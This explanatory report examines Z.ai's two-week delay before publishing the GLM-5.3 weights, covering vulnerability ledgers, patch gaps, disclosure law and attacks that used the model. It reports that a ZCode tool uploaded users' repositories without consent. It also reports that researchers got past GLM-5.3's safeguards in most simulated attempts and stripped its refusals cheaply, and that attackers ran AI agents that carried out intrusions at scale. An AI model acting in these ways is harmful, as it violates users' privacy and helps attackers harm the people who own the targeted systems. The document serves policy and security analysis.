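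Both OpenVuln and the planned audits could run on Z.ai's servers, so neither needed public weights. The delay let them run for two weeks before attackers had their own copies of the model. A maintainer who signed up on launch day and received a report the next morning would have had 13 days to act on it. There seems to be no public figure for how many projects used them during the delay.

Using these services also meant trusting Z.ai with the code. That matters little for an open-source project, whose code is already public, but a great deal for a company's private software. In September, a researcher discovered that ZCode had uploaded users' local repositories without their consent. Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that Z.ai apologised and published the tool's source code, but the researcher said its history of changes was missing.

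The delay also held back some defenders. As noze's *GLM-5.3* points out, organisations that cannot let their code leave their own network could not use the model until Z.ai published the weights.

Several organisations had tested the model on real software before the launch. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security groups including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They may also be the partners that evaluated GLM-5.3 during the delay. All of them are Chinese, but many of the projects in which they found flaws have maintainers in other countries.

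### What is in the ledger

On launch day, Z.ai published the results of this work in a register called *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"). It lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. The oldest dates from 1981, and the average flaw had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years.

Reports disagree about how serious the flaws are, though the ledger's breakdown settles the question. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical and high. SemiAnalysis gives the exact number, 1,097, but calls these flaws "medium-to-high severity" and attributes the figure to Z.ai's launch post. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) uses the same wording.

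| Severity | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 107 |
| High | 990 |
| Medium | 1,286 |
| Low | 53 |

The critical and high flaws add up to 1,097, while the medium and high flaws add up to 2,276. Axios is therefore right, and the launch post probably contains a translation error that other reports repeated.

A severity rating can drop once maintainers look at the flaw. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of Anthropic's findings critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. No such comparison exists for Z.ai's ledger, so 1,097 is best read as a first estimate.

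The ledger doesn't record how many flaws have been fixed, only that 53 are public and 2,383 are not. (Several of the public flaws are rated high-severity, so they are not the same 53 that are rated low-severity.) Finders normally publish a flaw once a fix exists, so most of the public ones have probably been fixed. Maintainers may also have fixed some of the others without announcing it. If the public flaws are a rough guide, about 2% of all the flaws had a known fix at launch.

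The ledger is also weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can find in two weeks, because all 2,436 entries were in it by 18 August at the latest. Axios credits them to Z.ai's "GLM models", in the plural. One FreeBSD flaw has a Chinese database number that appears to date from May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. People also did much of the work. According to noze, the security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of the flaws, or 56%, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai submitted another 537.

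### One flaw, from discovery to installation

None of Z.ai's public entries includes a detailed history, but a flaw from Project Glasswing shows the steps. The flaw was in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code that billions of devices use. When a device connects to a bank's website, the site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority that the device trusts. Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, and wrote an exploit. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine.

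The next step is to confirm the finding. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces each flaw, rates it again, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. This takes skilled people a lot of time, because many findings turn out to be worthless. noze notes that when the CyberGym researchers looked for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only 9 confirmed vulnerabilities that were previously unknown.

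The maintainers then have to understand the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Anthropic reported in May that this took two weeks on average for the high- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos Preview had found. The true average is probably longer. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them by then, and if Anthropic averaged over those 75, it left out the bugs that were still unpatched.

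AI does not yet reliably speed up writing patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved, and they often blocked one route but left another open.

wolfSSL's developers had released their patch by 22 May, but the patch protects a device only once it is installed. A company that builds wolfSSL into a router has to adopt the new version, test it and send out an update, which the router's owner then has to install. Some equipment takes much longer to update. According to jyn.dev, updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or a carefully staged rollout to avoid downtime.

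The usual disclosure deadlines allow time for all this. A finder normally publishes the details 90 days after discovering a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. According to the security firm VulnCheck, Anthropic can also give maintainers who are making progress an extra 14 days, which is the length of Z.ai's entire delay.

Even 90 days can be tight. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of the same email discussion as Lang's message, Stanley (2026) wrote as a coordinator for large open-source projects that their procedures were "bursting at the seams" from the number of reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

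On these figures, if someone had used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in an open-source project on 14 August and reported it that day, a patch would, on average, have arrived on 28 August, the same day as the weights. Users would have had no time to install it before the weights came out.

Two weeks is more useful to an organisation that runs its own code. A company that finds a vulnerability in its own website can fix it the same afternoon without asking anyone. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said patching went faster than in its open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. But such companies could already use tools like this to look for vulnerabilities, without waiting for GLM-5.3.

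### When a fix helps the attacker

Releasing a patch creates a new risk for users who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Security researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on this task at Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before it ships them to users. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into an attack that could read any file on a computer and steal saved passwords as soon as the user opened a web page. It compromised six recent Firefox releases.

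A rush of patches during the two weeks could therefore have partly backfired, because attackers could give the downloaded model any fix that maintainers had published but users had not installed by 28 August. Flaws are still worth patching, since the model might find them anyway. But any measure of the head start should include only the fixes that users have installed, and those take the longest.

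### Anthropic's ledger after seven months

Defenders fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, even with a much longer head start than two weeks. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public records by Garrity of VulnCheck. On 2 November, the company's ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws in nearly seven months.

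The real share is probably higher. On its dashboard for the same day, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or 12%. The two counts may differ because the ledger hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so some patched flaws may not yet be marked as fixed. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping.

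Both numbers are incomplete. Cornelißen points out that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them in Anthropic's ledger. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

For open-source software, though, progress was slow by either count. The dashboard's total rose from 421 patched flaws in early September to 629 on 2 November, or roughly 50 every two weeks across hundreds of projects. Z.ai's own ledger had 2,383 flaws that were not yet public on the day the company launched GLM-5.3.

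The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice, so the rise shows untidy bookkeeping and is little evidence of whether attackers would find the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, and on this point it is harsher than the data justify.

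VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. By October, Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service let maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could see, curl's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other 9.

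A patch "upstream", meaning in the project's own code, also has to reach users. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October on a Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. That is more than six times as long as Z.ai's delay.

### China's reporting rule

Z.ai and its partners are Chinese, so the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, affect whom they may tell about a flaw. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The regulations also forbid anyone to share details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals, except the provider of the affected product.

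The two-day reporting duty does not apply to Z.ai when it finds a flaw in someone else's software, such as the Linux kernel. The regulations only encourage it to tell the ministry. But the duty would probably apply to a Chinese phone maker that builds its products on Linux and hears about the flaw.

The ban on sharing limits the kind of head start Z.ai could offer. The company is allowed to report a Linux flaw to the Linux developers, but it probably could not have given its unpublished findings to a group of foreign security firms to help them prepare to detect attacks.

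Several of the ledger's public entries have numbers from CNNVD, a national vulnerability database run by a body under China's Ministry of State Security. Since 2021, critics abroad have worried that Chinese intelligence agencies could learn of flaws through official channels and use them before anyone fixes them. CNNVD also lists flaws that are already public elsewhere, so an entry does not show when the government first received the details or whether agencies could have used the flaw before it was fixed.

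### How much time the delay added

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders had therefore already lost two or three months of time to prepare, several times the two weeks that Z.ai's delay gave back.

The delay also looks small next to the head start Anthropic had created. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights 143 days later. Without the two-week delay, the interval would have been 129 days, so the delay lengthened it by about 11%.

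Even that assumes Z.ai would otherwise have published the weights on launch day. If Z.ai would have taken 11 days anyway, as it probably did with GLM-5.1, the safety review lengthened the interval by only about 2%.

Few defenders could use the whole interval. Only organisations that Anthropic had selected could search with Mythos Preview, and others had to use weaker models, at least at first. GLM-5.3 gave smaller teams a more capable tool from 14 August, but attackers also got access to it within the same two weeks.

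For most organisations, the best use of the time was routine security work. A hospital or a small business could install overdue updates, turn on multi-factor authentication and check that its systems kept proper logs. Updates mattered because GLM-5.3's strongest results were on known flaws, many of which already had patches. Anthropic had recommended much the same in May, and admitted that none of it was new advice. Two weeks is enough for some of this work, and Z.ai had at least given a date to work towards.

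### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-known case of a defender using a GLM model was in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out. American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

Those refusals are understandable because a filter receives the same material from a security team as it would from the attacker. To investigate a break-in, the team has to give a model the attacker's code and commands and ask what they do, what else they could reach and how to reproduce the attack. Running an open-weight model also lets the team keep the evidence, which may include passwords and customer data, on its own machines.

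This is a good argument for publishing weights, but it is only one case, and it concerns investigating an attack rather than finding flaws in advance. Because of the delay, a company that suffered a similar attack on 15 August would have had to either use GLM-5.2 or send the evidence to Z.ai's servers to use GLM-5.3, and Z.ai's filters might have blocked it too.

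## Did any rule require the delay, and what have other developers done?

No published rule required Z.ai to hold back the GLM-5.3 weights, so the delay appears to have been voluntary. Z.ai signed two sets of safety promises in 2024 that cover releases like this one, but neither is enforceable, and the company had not carried out the more demanding set.

### The promise in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu (now Z.ai) as a signatory and includes a statement from its chief executive, Peng Zhang. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

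AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, to explain how it chose them, and to check how close each model came. It also promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework along these lines before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

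Zhipu missed that deadline and apparently still had no framework when it launched GLM-5.3. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American AI evaluation group METR, included Zhipu among six signatories without a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework either. There is no sign that Z.ai published one in the ten weeks before the launch.

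With a framework, outsiders could have compared GLM-5.3's exploit scores with a limit that Z.ai had named before it knew them.

The Seoul text also fits this case imperfectly, because its promises concern "deploying" a model and it does not treat publishing the weights as a separate step. Z.ai deployed GLM-5.3 to every paying subscriber on 14 August, so on an ordinary reading its risk assessment was due before that date, not during the two weeks that followed. Z.ai may well have made one, but it did not publish it.

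A framework does not guarantee restraint. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published one, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line.

### The Chinese industry's own pledge

In December 2024 Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of domestic AI safety promises, translated in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The signatories call them self-regulation, and the text contains no penalties.

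It is less demanding than the Seoul text but closer to what happened with GLM-5.3. The companies promised to have specialists attack their models in tests before each release or update, to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", and to tell the public about risks through a model's documentation. A two-week review before publishing weights is a reasonable way to keep the first two promises. Z.ai did less to keep the third, since it included no findings from the review in its model card.

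### Chinese law and guidance

The binding Chinese rules on generative AI deal mainly with content. Under the Interim Measures, the main regulation, a company that offers a service to the public must remove unlawful output, retrain the model if necessary and report the incident to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these duties aren't directly tied to catastrophic risks. The duties do not limit how good a model may be at writing exploits or set a waiting period before a developer publishes weights.

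In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the article is in the chapter on state support for cybersecurity and lists government tasks such as improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring.

Official guidance goes further, but it is not law. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary describes version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards body released in September 2025. The framework responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models and includes a scheme for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first version a "toolbox".

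Chinese officials and scholars were already discussing stricter rules when Z.ai made its decision. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published the day before the GLM-5.3 launch, describes several proposals. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that people could use to find system vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that ban would cover GLM-5.3 and probably every other good coding model.

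The limits that the Chinese government was considering for the most advanced models had not become law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found only reported meetings, led by the Ministry of Commerce, and no published regulation. Zhipu attended those meetings, along with Alibaba and ByteDance, so it knew about the possible limits and had a reason to show that a company could manage the risk itself.

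There is no evidence that Chinese officials privately asked for the delay, though they could have. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing can stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Z.ai gave its own reasons for the delay and published the weights on the day it had announced, which suggests that the decision was its own.

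China formally proposed AI export controls on 16 October, seven weeks after Z.ai released the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would apply to the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not to API access. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), a weaker source, adds that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

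A future GLM model might fall under either item. Analysts cited in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said in a headline that the controls were "not the end of open weight". If the final version keeps the exception for APIs, Chinese law will treat hosted access more leniently than downloads, as Z.ai did during its two-week delay of the weights.

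### European and American law

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding rule for this release. It covers foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, and publishing the weights does not exempt the most powerful models. A developer of a model with "systemic risk" must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, 12 days before the GLM-5.3 launch.

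The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Z.ai has not published a total, but outsiders can estimate it, because basic training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model uses 40 billion weights at a time. If its base model saw the same 28.5 trillion tokens as GLM-5's, the total is

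6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴,

or about two-thirds of the threshold. Post-training counts as well, and Z.ai has done a lot of it since February. It would have had to add nearly half as much computing again to cross the line, which is possible but not obvious. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class if it judges the model to be equally capable.

Other general-purpose models have lighter duties, mostly to supply documentation, and open-source models are exempt from much of that. GLM-5.3 may not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require separate permission for particular commercial uses, and Z.ai's security-review clause looks like such a requirement.

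Even if all these duties applied, they would not explain the delay. The Act sets no waiting period for weights, and its duties begin when a developer first puts the model on the EU market, whether as a download or as a hosted service. They would therefore have begun on 14 August, when European subscribers got access to GLM-5.3.

American law did not require the delay either. Cheung and Wang found that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. California's law on frontier models applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, about 15 times the estimate for GLM-5.3's basic training.

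The US government required some of the restraint that American developers showed in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic has since restored Fable 5 for all users.

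### What other developers held back

Developers have limited access to their models in very different ways, and only some of them gave safety as the reason.

| Case | What the developer withheld | From whom | For how long | Stated test for release | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Weights of the largest version | Everyone except research partners | Almost nine months | No fixed test; OpenAI watched for misuse | Public reports and partners' studies |
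| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Weights | The public | About three weeks past the planned date | Further safety tests, with no date | Model card and worst-case tests |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The whole model | Everyone except selected organisations | No end date | Safeguards good enough for general use | System card and a ledger of flaws |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Cyber functions without filters | Everyone except vetted partners | No end date | Better controls on who gets access | System card and a list of blocked uses |
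| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber (June 2026) | A specialised cyber model | Everyone except verified defenders | No end date | Verification of each user | Benchmark scores |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Weights | The public | 11 days | None known; a fixed date | None tied to the wait |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Weights | The public | 14 days | A fixed date and a completed review | Launch benchmarks, but no review results |
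| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | Weights | The public | No end date known | None known | None known on safety |

GPT-2 is the oldest well-known case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full model in August, which weakened OpenAI's control over the technology.

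In 2019, OpenAI published more about what it was watching for with GPT-2 than Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, though GPT-2 was harmless by 2026 standards. OpenAI shared the model with outside researchers, who studied whether people believed its text and whether extremists could adapt it, and released their findings along with its own.

OpenAI's later case is the closest to Z.ai's. The company first postponed its open-weight model in June 2025, for reasons unrelated to safety. On 11 July, a few days before the new date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second postponement to run more safety tests. He did not know how long they would take, and he noted that publishing weights is irreversible. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August with the results of its worst-case tests. Its delay was only slightly longer than Z.ai's, but outsiders learned much more than they did from Z.ai.

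Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so its restrictions cover who may use its hosted service and for what. Z.ai withheld the GLM-5.3 weights but let subscribers use the model during the delay, so a subscriber who wanted to misuse it only had to get past Z.ai's filters. Anyone who wanted to misuse Anthropic's Mythos Preview first had to get into a partner organisation.

Two months after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, which has much of the same ability but with filters, and it kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI makes organisations register before they can use its models that are best at exploits. Z.ai borrowed this approach for its trusted access programme.

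Alibaba probably withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max for commercial reasons. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that the company launched the model to compete with the best American ones. Alibaba had done much the same with the strongest model in its Qwen 3.6 series. Webster thinks the most likely reason for that earlier decision is that Alibaba gains from bringing customers to its large cloud business. The company published weights again with Qwen 3.8, but asked other hosts for a share of their revenue. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a January argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted full releases and managers who wanted income from the API.

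The length of a delay reveals little about the reason for it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. That gap was only three days shorter than Z.ai's, yet accounts of it mention no safety review.

### A date or a test

Z.ai's delay had an end date from the start, but Anthropic has not said when it will lift its restriction on the riskiest uses of Fable 5. Anthropic expects to block activities such as exploit development "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

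When a developer delays a release until a fixed date, reviewers can use the time to improve the model or its filters, but they can stop the release only if the company is willing to break a public promise. When the release depends on a test, a bad result automatically prolongs the delay. The Seoul commitments call for this second kind of delay, in which a company withholds a model for as long as its risks exceed the threshold. Z.ai had agreed to that principle in 2024, but in August 2026 the date was the only part of its promise that outsiders could check.

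With a fixed date, defenders know how long they have, and customers know when they can install the model. The developer also can't use safety as an excuse to keep a valuable model to itself indefinitely. Anthropic's condition leaves it open to the suspicion of doing so, because the company alone decides when its controls are good enough and has not published a measure for them.

Z.ai would also have lost more business from an open-ended delay than Anthropic does. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in a 2025 interview, quoted by Cheung and Wang, that a Chinese company has to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Many American customers would have had no use for GLM-5.3 until the weights came out, and some might have gone to Moonshot. A short delay with a firm date was the cautious option that put the least business at risk.

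A developer could set both an earliest release date and a result the model must achieve by then, and promise to publish the result either way. OpenAI came fairly close with gpt-oss. It had a risk threshold and published the result, but gave no date.

Tests that measure a model against what is already available also have a weakness, because that baseline changes over time. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but accepts that it may find the ones those models can. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, makes the same kind of comparison and gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would be serious, but the same jailbreak would count for nothing today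 because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for a single decision, since blocking what attackers can easily get elsewhere achieves little. Over time, though, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Once the GLM-5.3 weights were public, every flaw the model could find counted under Anthropic's definition as one that a widely available model could find, so other developers had less reason to block their own models from finding it. A developer that wants to avoid this needs at least one absolute limit, such as a maximum number of working browser exploits. GLM-5.3 would have been a hard case under a relative test too, because it was the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it was released.

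### Was this a first for China?

Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". He said it showed that the management of open-weight risks in China was becoming more sophisticated.

The first claim is narrow, and none of the earlier Chinese cases described here contradicts it, including Kimi K3. It covers only public justifications, so a lab that had quietly delayed a model for safety would not be a counterexample. It is limited to Chinese labs because OpenAI had done the same in 2019 and 2025. It also covers only delays, which excludes the models that Alibaba and ByteDance have kept closed.

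Later events support the second claim less clearly. Z.ai did not apply the same caution to GLM-5.3-Flash, and Qwen4-Max appears to have stayed closed for business reasons. The best later example is Moonshot, which removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October because of cyber risk and published the effect. Moonshot changed its model rather than delaying it, so Z.ai's still seems to be the only delay of this kind.

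The new caution may also not have been settled inside Z.ai. On 17 July, four weeks before the launch, a senior engineer there told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of such large models changes little for China's security. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale, and that the United States has that power but already has stronger models. But criminals can rent machines, or may need only one good exploit.

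Wagner is well informed, but Concordia AI has an interest in Chinese companies adopting such practices. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in 2025 Concordia AI helped the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab publish a detailed process for managing the risks of frontier models. Z.ai could have adopted that process, or written its own, a year before it had to decide what to do with GLM-5.3.

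## Has GLM-5.3 been used in attacks, and should its weights have been released?

Attackers who broke into South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used GLM-5.3, but only in a supporting role. A public search has found no other reported case that names the model.

### The attacks on record

In the first few weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, nobody publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert quotes his newsletter post of 6 October, in which he found "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the release. The Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3*, on Donweb's blog, summarises the same post. Lambert also said that he still had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that it would take years to know the true answer.

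The Korean breaches had started to become public by then. Seven financial institutions disclosed them between late September and early October. Citing the South Korean broadcaster SBS, Vehent (2026) reports in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in support. Vehent does not say what GLM-5.3 contributed.

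The attackers ran these models through ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses). ARTEX appeared in July 2026. It has no model of its own. It divides an attack among several agents, sends their questions to the model the user chooses, and carries out the answers.

The attackers in Korea seem to have needed little of the skill that had worried Z.ai. They got in through a service for checking the progress of a loan and a mobile system for employees, both of which returned a record to anyone who sent the right identifier, without checking whether that person was allowed to see it. The attackers tried one identifier after another and collected the results in bulk, which takes more persistence than ingenuity. Vehent points out that security engineers have been reporting flaws like this for twenty years.

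Two other ARTEX campaigns followed in October. Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike use the names Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA for two hacking groups linked to China.

| Campaign | Targets | Main ways in | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance, September–October | Seven institutions | Services that did not check who was asking | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in support |
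| Storm-0940, reported 21 October | Customers of a ConnectWise application | The application's trusted access to their systems | None |
| VAPOR PANDA, from 17 October | More than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries | Misconfigured services, old keys, password guessing | DeepSeek and one unidentified commercial model |

In the VAPOR PANDA campaign, AI agents entered more than 1,500 commands an hour into hacked networks, compared with about 40 for a person typing, according to Trent's summary of CrowdStrike's report, *ARTEX at Scale* (2026). A human operator still chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations. A much higher figure of about 70% of the targets, from press comments, includes cases with weaker evidence.

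### A rise in attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to people combining widely available attack frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency named ARTEX and five other frameworks but did not single out GLM-5.3.

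The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting any new kind of weakness, and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but they were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports can be right if most of the additional attacks, like the ones in Korea, used unprotected services and stolen passwords rather than newly discovered flaws.

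The FBI had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. On 5 December, Newsweek reported another FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, so a rise that began in September is consistent with the model having contributed. But ARTEX had come out only weeks before, attackers also had DeepSeek's models, and illegal resellers sell access to closed models. Any of these could have produced a rise at about the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 in particular contributed.

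### Why investigators rarely learn which model an attacker used

A company that discovers a break-in has records of the requests that reached its systems, but not the text a model wrote on the attacker's machine. Microsoft saw Storm-0940's requests coming from curl and two Python libraries, all widely used. The traffic in Korea came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and no single request looked unusual. An exploit written by GLM-5.3 may look the same as one written by DeepSeek's model or by a person.

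Investigators therefore depend on somebody's logs or on the attackers' mistakes. The developer of a hosted model may recognise an attack in its records. Malware sometimes contains the name of the model it contacts. In June 2025 Google found that a tool used by the Russian group APT28 was sending requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face. CrowdStrike identified ARTEX in the Korean case because it recovered configuration files and session histories from the attackers' servers. Even records like these may not be enough to identify a model. CrowdStrike had transcripts from VAPOR PANDA's agents, but the second model is still unidentified.

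If attackers run a downloaded model themselves, the model's developer has no logs of its use. Google has seen a China-linked group install open-weight models in victims' cloud accounts, so that the models ran on the victims' own machines.

According to Donweb's summary, Lambert argued that public information ties most known attacks to closed models rather than open ones. Attackers may well have preferred closed models, which are usually better. But the public record is also skewed towards closed models, because the companies that run them look for misuse and publish reports about it, and nobody does that for a copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server.

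The absence of named cases as of 6 October was some evidence against widespread use of GLM-5.3 but almost none against a handful of attacks. As a rough calculation, suppose investigators publicly name the model in one out of ten AI-assisted attacks. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 five times by then, the chance that nobody would have named it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they had used it 50 times, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real rate. Victims also often take weeks or months to notice and report a break-in, which makes an early absence of named cases weaker evidence.

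Not knowing which model attackers used matters less for judging predictions of disaster. If attackers had used AI to shut down a country's hospitals or power supply, people would have noticed the damage.

### Does a downloadable model arm attackers?

In an essay of 17 August, *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that it does. Anthropic has made the same case with test results. Fasano and colleagues, who had found GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

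Anthropic removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 on its first attempt, spending about $4,400 on computing, Donweb reports, and several other developers posted versions without refusals within days.

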